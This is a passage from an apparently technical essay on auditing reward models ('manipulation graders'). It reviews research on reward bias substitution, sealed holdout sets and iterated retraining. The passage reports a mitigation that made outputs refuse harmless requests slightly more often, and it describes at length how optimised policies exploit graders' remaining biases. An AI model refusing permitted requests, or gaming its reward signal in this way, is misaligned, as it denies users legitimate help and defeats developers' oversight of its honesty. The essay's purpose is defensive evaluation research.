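The most important condition, which Lamparth and colleagues state, is that the audited texts come from a different distribution than the starting policy's writing. If developers instead sample the audited texts from the starting policy and know β, they can estimate what the optimised policy will do by weighting each text in proportion to exp(R/β), where R is its reward. This works poorly when optimisation favours texts that the starting policy rarely writes. If that policy writes one argument in a thousand as a list of questions and answers, a sample of 400 has a 67% chance of containing none, in which case reweighting cannot account for them.

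The theorem also proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common. The proof assumes normal distributions and a reward that adds up features, which keeps the algebra short. Two of the four outcomes require a correlation of exactly zero, although small correlations would be enough if developers ignored small shifts. The proof also assumes that the policy reaches its theoretical optimum, which doesn't happen in real training.

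Another assumption of the theorem is that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. Lamparth and colleagues admit that this is doubtful even for simple features, since a very short answer has no room for many exclamation marks. It is much more doubtful for the side an argument takes, because changing the side usually changes the evidence too. The theorem therefore applies more naturally to style than to conclusions.

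Even when the starting policy is fixed, an audit that records only which text scores higher can also miss a change that affects the policy. Doubling every raw score leaves all the rankings unchanged, so the audit would give the same result. But for the policy, doubling the reward is equivalent to halving β, which makes it exploit any remaining bias more strongly. An audit of raw score gaps would at least detect the change.

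### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to correct biases in preference learning. They checked whether each study had measured changes in the quality of the optimised policy's output and shifts in other irrelevant cues. None of the 30 had enough of both measurements to establish that the mitigation had succeeded.

With five of the methods, quality fell in at least one setting. One method, by Singhal and colleagues, balanced long and short answers in the training data. Its policy won 57% of simulated comparisons with an uncorrected policy on one dataset but only 44% on another. For two of the five, the decline appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the method. One of those two came from their own earlier work with other colleagues, so they applied the strict standard to themselves as well.

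Twelve others reported better quality from the optimised policy, though not in every test. They include Crome, RRM and the MMD penalty of Wang and colleagues, all described earlier. The conditional version of the MMD penalty lowered accuracy on IMDB reviews. When Kim and colleagues retested another of the twelve, a length correction called ODIN, its policy won 12% of length-adjusted comparisons, against 19% for the uncorrected policy. Lamparth and colleagues note that in both cases the experiment itself may have failed. Most of the twelve measured no other cue in the policy's output, and those that did mainly measured length. Crome's evaluation also counted refusals. The responses it chose refused harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than those chosen by an ordinary reward model. None of the 30 measured how confident the policy sounded, which shifted in the length-penalty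 experiment.

The remaining thirteen, including Li and colleagues' helper network and Ye and colleagues' correlation penalty, do not isolate the correction's effect on a policy's quality.

The survey is good evidence that researchers have rarely looked for substitution, but poor evidence of how often it happens, because a method may have worked perfectly even if nobody took the right measurements. Some of the judgements are also debatable. For example, Park and colleagues reported that a length penalty reduced their policy's win rate from about 56% to about 45% in one setting, and described the drop as not statistically significant. Lamparth and colleagues estimate that the drop was significant, though it came from single training runs. Most of the 30 papers concern length or similar features of general answers, so applying the survey to manipulation graders is an extrapolation.

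### What fresh pairs can still measure

Testers can solve much of the problem with repeating an audit by writing new style-swapped pairs, on new topics, after training, because the grader cannot have memorised them. A grader that had learned only the old pairs would again be likely to fail, so the likelihood ratio of a pass would rise back towards 9.5. New pairs also correct for lucky selection, since the best of the 50 equally biased graders would go back to flipping on about 10% of them.

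Encouraging evidence suggests that even old test data can remain useful. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) retested models from almost a decade of intensive work on a photograph benchmark, using 10,000 new photographs collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. Each extra point of accuracy on the old photographs corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones. If later models had mainly been exploiting quirks of the old photographs, their advantage should have shrunk on the new ones.

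Recht and colleagues separate three possible causes of the drop: adaptation to the old test images, a difference between the old and new images, and chance. They attribute most of the drop to the difference between the images, because the new photographs seem to have been slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest new photographs, accuracy returned almost to its original level.

The ImageNet researchers used the test photographs to compare and tune models, but trained the models on other images. The replication is therefore reassuring about using an audit to select a manipulation grader, but offers little reassurance to developers who have trained a grader on the audited pairs themselves. Recht and colleagues mention training on the test set as the extreme case of adaptation.

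An audit used as a training target is also better evidence of which grader is less biased than of how biased each one is. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes that one response to repeated test use is to give up claims about scores and keep only claims about rankings. Rankings may be enough for choosing between two image classifiers, but for a manipulation penalty, the size of the remaining bias matters. The less biased of two graders may still be unsafe to use, because even a gap of 0.05 between two sides can lead a strongly optimised policy to argue almost always for one of them.

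The drop on ImageNet also suggests that results on fresh pairs can be hard to interpret. If a grader flips more often on new pairs than on old ones, it may have memorised the old pairs, or the new ones may be harder. Recht and colleagues could separate the same two explanations for the ImageNet drop only by comparing many models.

Two features of image benchmarks may have protected them from overfitting through test reuse. First, ImageNet has 1,000 categories, while a flip test has only two outcomes. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that a large number of possible answers limits how much anyone can gain by reusing a test. Second, ImageNet researchers mostly pursued overall accuracy, while a good audit of a grader reports many numbers, such as separate gaps for style, side, topic and tactic.

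*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that, in the worst case, this extra detail increases the test set size needed to estimate the best score correctly under any weighting of the criteria. With a fixed number of criteria, the size needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of models tried. If the number of criteria also grows with that logarithm, the test set must grow with the square root of the number of models, so four times as many models require twice as many examples.

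Allouah and Duchi also attacked four real language-model benchmarks. Their program submitted thousands of random "routers", each of which chose between two language models for every prompt, and used the feedback to combine them into a final entry. When the feedback covered only an overall score, the final entry came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials. When it covered each task separately, this happened in 95.2% of trials. They leave open how often ordinary development has the same problem. Developers who adjust a grader after every detailed audit use the kind of feedback that made the attack work, even though they are not attacking the grader.

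A policy's arguments change in response to its grader. Fresh pairs don't address this change, and neither does the ImageNet replication, where the photographs did not change in response to the classifiers.

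## Audits that stay informative after the grader has been trained

Testing a grader on fresh pairs cannot show how it treats a cue that nobody paired, or what a policy will write once its reward depends on the grader's score. The six-step audit below adds measurements that can provide some of this information.

| Step | Problem it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve whole families of cues | After training on a cue, its audit no longer gives evidence about other cues | The grader keeps any bias on the reserved cues |
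| Seal a set of pairs | Memorisation and lucky selection | New pairs, human checks and limited use |
| Optimise a policy briefly against the grader | The policy's arguments may differ from the audited ones | Computing time |
| Swap the policy's own arguments | The grader may be biased only on such texts | Rewriting and checking after every run |
| Measure cues the training did not target | Optimisation may have moved to another cue | Someone has to list and measure the cues |
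| Judge truth and manipulation independently | The grader's score cannot show whether honesty improved | Skilled human time |

### Reserving families of cues

A family is a group of cues that work in a similar way. Civic speeches, sermons and advertisements vary an argument's register, while hedges and absolute claims vary its certainty. Holding back a few ornate arguments tests whether the grader has learned to ignore ornate prose. To test whether training helped with a cue it never covered, an audit can hold back every pair that varies certainty. This is the best available approximation of a test on cues nobody has thought of. Results on a trained cue are a poor substitute for it, because in the rate-matching experiments the method that did better on the trained cue transferred worse on one of the two models.

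*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of test on a bias detector, a model that criticises a judge's verdict so that the judge can reconsider. The detector's developers had trained it on biases concerning answer order, length, majority opinion and positive tone. Yin and colleagues tested it with three judges on three new biases, towards fabricated citations, assertive wording and professional formatting. Accuracy was lower than with ordinary prompting in five of the nine pairings of judge and bias, higher in three and the same in one.

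The falls were only 1 to 3 percentage points on 500 examples each, so the result is better evidence of unreliable transfer than of harm. All three rises were for fabricated citations, and one was nearly 11 points. Missing training data is not the whole explanation, because the detector made all three judges less consistent about answer order, a bias it had been trained on.

A manipulation audit could not reuse these test sets. They put the cue on the wrong answer and removed it from the right one, which rewards graders that overcorrect. A fabricated citation is also a manipulative tactic under most definitions. In a better pair for this family, both versions would cite the same genuine study, but only one would add the researcher's titles and university.

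Reserving a family leaves its bias uncorrected, but developers can avoid this by rotating which family they leave out. With five families, they train five trial graders, each on a different set of four, and measure each grader's gaps on the remaining family. They then train the final grader on all five. The trial results estimate how well the training carries over to a new family. This method requires five extra training runs, and it doesn't test the final grader itself on a new family.

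### How many pairs to seal

People who do not train the grader should keep the sealed set, and its topics should be absent from the grader's training data. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that every judge they trained was somewhat less accurate on questions it had not seen in training.

The size of the set depends on the difference the audit has to detect. Suppose developers want to distinguish a grader that flips on 5% of pairs from one that flips on 10%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when the true rates are equal (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real (80% power). The number of pairs per group is

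n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two flip rates and p̄ is their average. The constants 1.96 and 0.842 correspond to the chosen significance and power. With rates of 0.05 and 0.10, the formula gives (0.730 + 0.312)² / 0.0025, or about 435 pairs for each grader.

The audit can use fewer pairs in total if both graders score the same ones. About 155 shared pairs are enough if the better grader flips only on pairs where the worse one also flips, but the audit still needs about 440 if their flips are unrelated. Testing five cue families separately takes five times as many pairs. Distinguishing 5% from 7.5% takes about 1,470 pairs per group.

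Flip rates also miss gaps too small to change a verdict, so the audit should record the average signed gap too. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.15 across pairs, detecting an average gap of 0.05 takes about 70 pairs, and detecting one of 0.01 takes about 1,770. The smaller gap can still matter when a strongly optimised policy can choose its side.

### Using the sealed set more than once

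Developers who adjust a grader after each look at the sealed set gradually turn that set into a training target. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a reusable holdout that limits how much each look reveals. In their main version, Thresholdout, developers access the sealed pairs only through a program. They submit a measurement already made on their own working pairs, such as a grader's flip rate. If the sealed pairs give nearly the same result, the program only confirms the match. Otherwise it returns the sealed pairs' result with random noise added.

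The developers therefore learn very little about any particular pair. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of safe queries can grow exponentially with the size of the sealed set, as long as the number of mismatches grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this quadratic limit as a weakness and proposes a design that gives only yes-or-no answers.

A second argument by Dwork and colleagues shows why it helps for an audit to return short answers, such as pass or fail. After k pass-or-fail results, at most 2^k different histories could have influenced the next grader, so the risk of a misleading audit grows by a factor of at most 2^k. If a grader has a true flip rate of 10%, a standard bound puts its chance of showing 5% or less on 435 pairs at no more than 0.07%. After ten results, that limit is 1,024 times higher, about 71%, which is too high to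 offer much protection. Doubling the set to 870 pairs lowers the ten-result limit to 0.05%.

Thresholdout suits a grader trained on swapped pairs only if the developers choose their working pairs carefully. If they use the training pairs, the grader will probably flip on fewer of them than of the sealed pairs, so nearly every query will count as a mismatch and use up some of the allowance. The allowance would last longer if they compared the sealed set with pairs that had guided decisions but had never been used for training.

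The guarantee also assumes that every sealed example is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. It covers only the accuracy of measurements on that distribution, and an optimised policy writes from a different one. The holdout also cannot detect a cue that never varies in its pairs, or correct the label when a tester has marked a false deadline as a change of style.

### Auditing what the policy writes

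Developers can sample the texts that matter by briefly optimising a policy against the retrained grader. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends using best-of-N selection or a short reinforcement learning run. This takes little compute for small models, since Lamparth and colleagues needed a single GPU for each of their runs.

A short test can miss behaviours that take longer to develop. The question-and-answer list described earlier, which occurs in one response in a thousand, appears in only about 6% of batches of 64. Best-of-64 selection therefore cannot make it common, although full optimisation could. Comparing copies of the policy saved at several points during a reinforcement learning run would at least show whether a behaviour is still becoming more common when the run stops.

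Singh and colleagues give a reason to keep the texts current. They trained three models as judges of maths answers, each with three training methods, using answers from weaker, mostly older models. All nine judges were less accurate on answers from stronger models, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on the stronger models' answers instead raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so harder examples do not fully explain the drop. No policy had optimised against these judges. Optimisation could produce a larger shift, because it favours texts that the grader scores too leniently.

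The next step is to swap the policy's own arguments. Suppose the policy starts writing its arguments about buses as questions and answers. A tester has a language model rewrite a sample of them as ordinary paragraphs and then back again, as RATE requires. If the paragraphs score higher for manipulation than the versions converted back, the grader is rewarding the question-and-answer format. The tester does not need to suspect this cue before the run, because it shows up in the policy's behaviour.

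Swapping the conclusion takes more work than swapping the style. If the policy's argument contains a false deadline, the opposing argument needs an equally serious trick, and people have to confirm that the two match. They have to repeat this after every run, so developers will probably be able to produce far fewer conclusion-swapped pairs than style-swapped ones.

### What Theorem 3.10 adds

Sealing more pairs or adding more cues to a fixed audit does not escape Theorem 3.9, which showed that such an audit cannot always tell a successful mitigation from a harmful one. Theorem 3.10 in *Reward Bias Substitution* shows that measurements on the policies can. Developers optimise two policies from the same starting point with the same β, one against the grader before the mitigation and one against the grader after it. They then calculate:

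- Δⱼ, the average level of cue j in the second policy's output minus its level in the first's, for every irrelevant cue except the targeted one.
- ΔJ, the same difference in true quality.

These measurements distinguish successful mitigation from contaminated success, bias substitution and overcorrection, as defined earlier. Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by these same quantities, so the proof is short and the theorem is useful mainly as a list of what to measure.

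The theorem makes two demanding assumptions, that developers have access to true quality and that they have a correct list of the irrelevant cues. It also assumes that scores are bounded, that cues do not duplicate each other and, like Theorem 3.9, that cues can vary independently.

For a manipulation grader, true quality would have to include honesty. Fact-checkers could verify the claims, and trained readers could compare arguments for manipulation without seeing the grader's scores. Lamparth and colleagues warn that a judge built to the same specification as the reward will repeat the reward's errors. As with Paired Prompts, agreement from a second model does not remove this risk. Human judgements are expensive because the audit needs enough comparisons for readers' disagreements to average out.

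Measurements are also noisy, so Lamparth and colleagues suggest counting a cue as shifted only if the change exceeds the margin expected from chance. An audit of ten independent cues at the 5% level will still flag at least one about 40% of the time even if none has moved. They accept these false alarms in order to catch more real shifts. Small audits have wide margins, which makes them more likely to miss real shifts, even large ones. Developers can guard against this by deciding in advance how large a shift they would tolerate, then collecting enough data to rule out anything larger.

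The classification can also miss exploits that the two optimised policies share, because it compares them only with each other. If both hedge far more than the starting policy, and by the same amount, Δⱼ for hedging is zero and the mitigation can count as a success even though the second policy still exploits hedging. To measure residual exploitability, developers should also compare the second policy with the starting policy. Averages can hide changes too. A policy that now always supports the bus plan and always opposes rent control may look balanced if the audit only counts how often it supports public spending.

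### Prescriptions and their limit

Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the policy's output. An audit of a manipulation grader could usefully also track hedging, emotional tone and which side the output takes.

They also recommend reporting the spread of scores on a fixed set of texts before and after the mitigation. Suppose the manipulation penalty uses raw scores, and training on swapped pairs halves every score. This has the same effect as halving the penalty's weight, so the policy exploits each remaining bias less, but the penalty also does less to discourage real manipulation. If the developers later raise the weight to restore the penalty, the exploitation returns. Comparing policies at the same spread of scores helps developers avoid mistaking a weaker penalty for a fairer one.

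It also follows from Theorem 3.9 that the test should be repeated with at least two starting policies from different model families. Two graders, two starting policies and four random seeds make 16 training runs.

If the correction doesn't improve quality, developers can try it at several strengths. An improvement at half strength suggests that the full correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the correction may have removed something useful, such as the grader's response to emotional pressure, along with its response to ornate prose.

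Even a clean result on all these tests covers only the cues on the list. Lamparth and colleagues propose describing such a result as "no substitution within the measured panel".

### Adding each new cue to the training

When an audit finds a new cue, the obvious response is to write pairs for it, retrain the grader and audit again with new material. Repeating this might steadily reduce what a policy can exploit, or it might only move the bias from one cue to the next.

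*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) gives a theoretical case for convergence. It analyses a cycle in which people find a classifier's errors, add them to the data and train a new classifier. If each classifier fits its data perfectly, no two classifiers share an error, so at most 20 of them can have an error rate above 5%.

Experiments in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) offer some support. Crowdworkers spent 20 rounds writing sentences to fool a model. Their success rate fell when researchers updated the model between rounds, but stayed roughly constant when the model was left unchanged.

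Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, study a cycle closer to the one a grader would go through. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences on the latest policy's answers, retrained a reward model and optimised a policy against it. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgement. Over the rounds, the small reward models matched the large one better, and the policies exploited them less. Keeping the data from every round worked far better than the alternatives. Restarting from the original policy each time was also reliable, whereas policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early exploitation. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some exploitation remained after the fourth.

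Repeated retraining may not converge if each round of training is imperfect. Shirali and colleagues prove that if each classifier can have an error rate of up to ε on its data, three rounds and a majority vote reduce the error to the order of ε², or roughly 1% when ε is 10%. They also prove that further rounds need not help, even when all the earlier data is kept, because a new classifier can misjudge cases that earlier ones got right. These error rates are averages over a fixed population of examples, so a policy can seek out the remaining 1% and produce mostly those cases.

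Wrong labels do more harm to the cycle as the grader improves. Suppose testers mislabel 5% of pairs, for instance by treating false urgency as style. If the grader is wrong on 20% of pairs, mislabelled pairs that it judged correctly make up about 17% of its apparent failures. If it is wrong on only 1%, they make up about 84%, so adding the apparent failures to the training data would mostly train it on wrong labels. Shirali and colleagues prove this more generally. Wolf and colleagues' experiment largely avoided the problem because a single model supplied all the labels, so their result may be more favourable than one with human labels.

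A bias appearing on a new cue does not by itself show that the cycle is failing. Suppose four uncorrelated cues affect the reward equally, and developers remove one per round. They adjust β so that the policy always moves the same distance from its starting point, a KL of 0.5. Ignoring the honest part of the reward, the model used earlier for plainness and hedging gives these results:

| Biased cues left | Drift in each remaining cue | Total reward gained from cues |
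|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The policy relies increasingly on each remaining cue, but its total gain from irrelevant cues halves. If each round of training instead created a new bias of equal strength, four cues would remain and the total would stay at 2.00, even though every audit of a corrected cue would find no bias.

The gap between the policy's gain in reward and its gain in independently judged quality therefore shows whether the cycle is converging or the bias is only moving to other cues. It has to be measured every round at the same KL and the same spread of scores, and the judgements must never be used to train the grader, or they become another target. If the gap shrinks, the cycle is converging. If it stays constant while audits of the corrected cues come back clean, the bias is moving. The rate at which testers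 find new cues is weaker evidence, because it also falls when they run out of ideas.

Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that the gap shrinks quickly and then levels off above zero. Baldo and colleagues ran a single round of retraining, after which the policy exploited mostly different habits. They did not compare total exploitation before and after at a fixed KL, so their result does not show whether the gap levels off. If the gap for a manipulation grader levels off after three or four rounds, developers would probably do better to limit how far the policy can move than to write more pairs.
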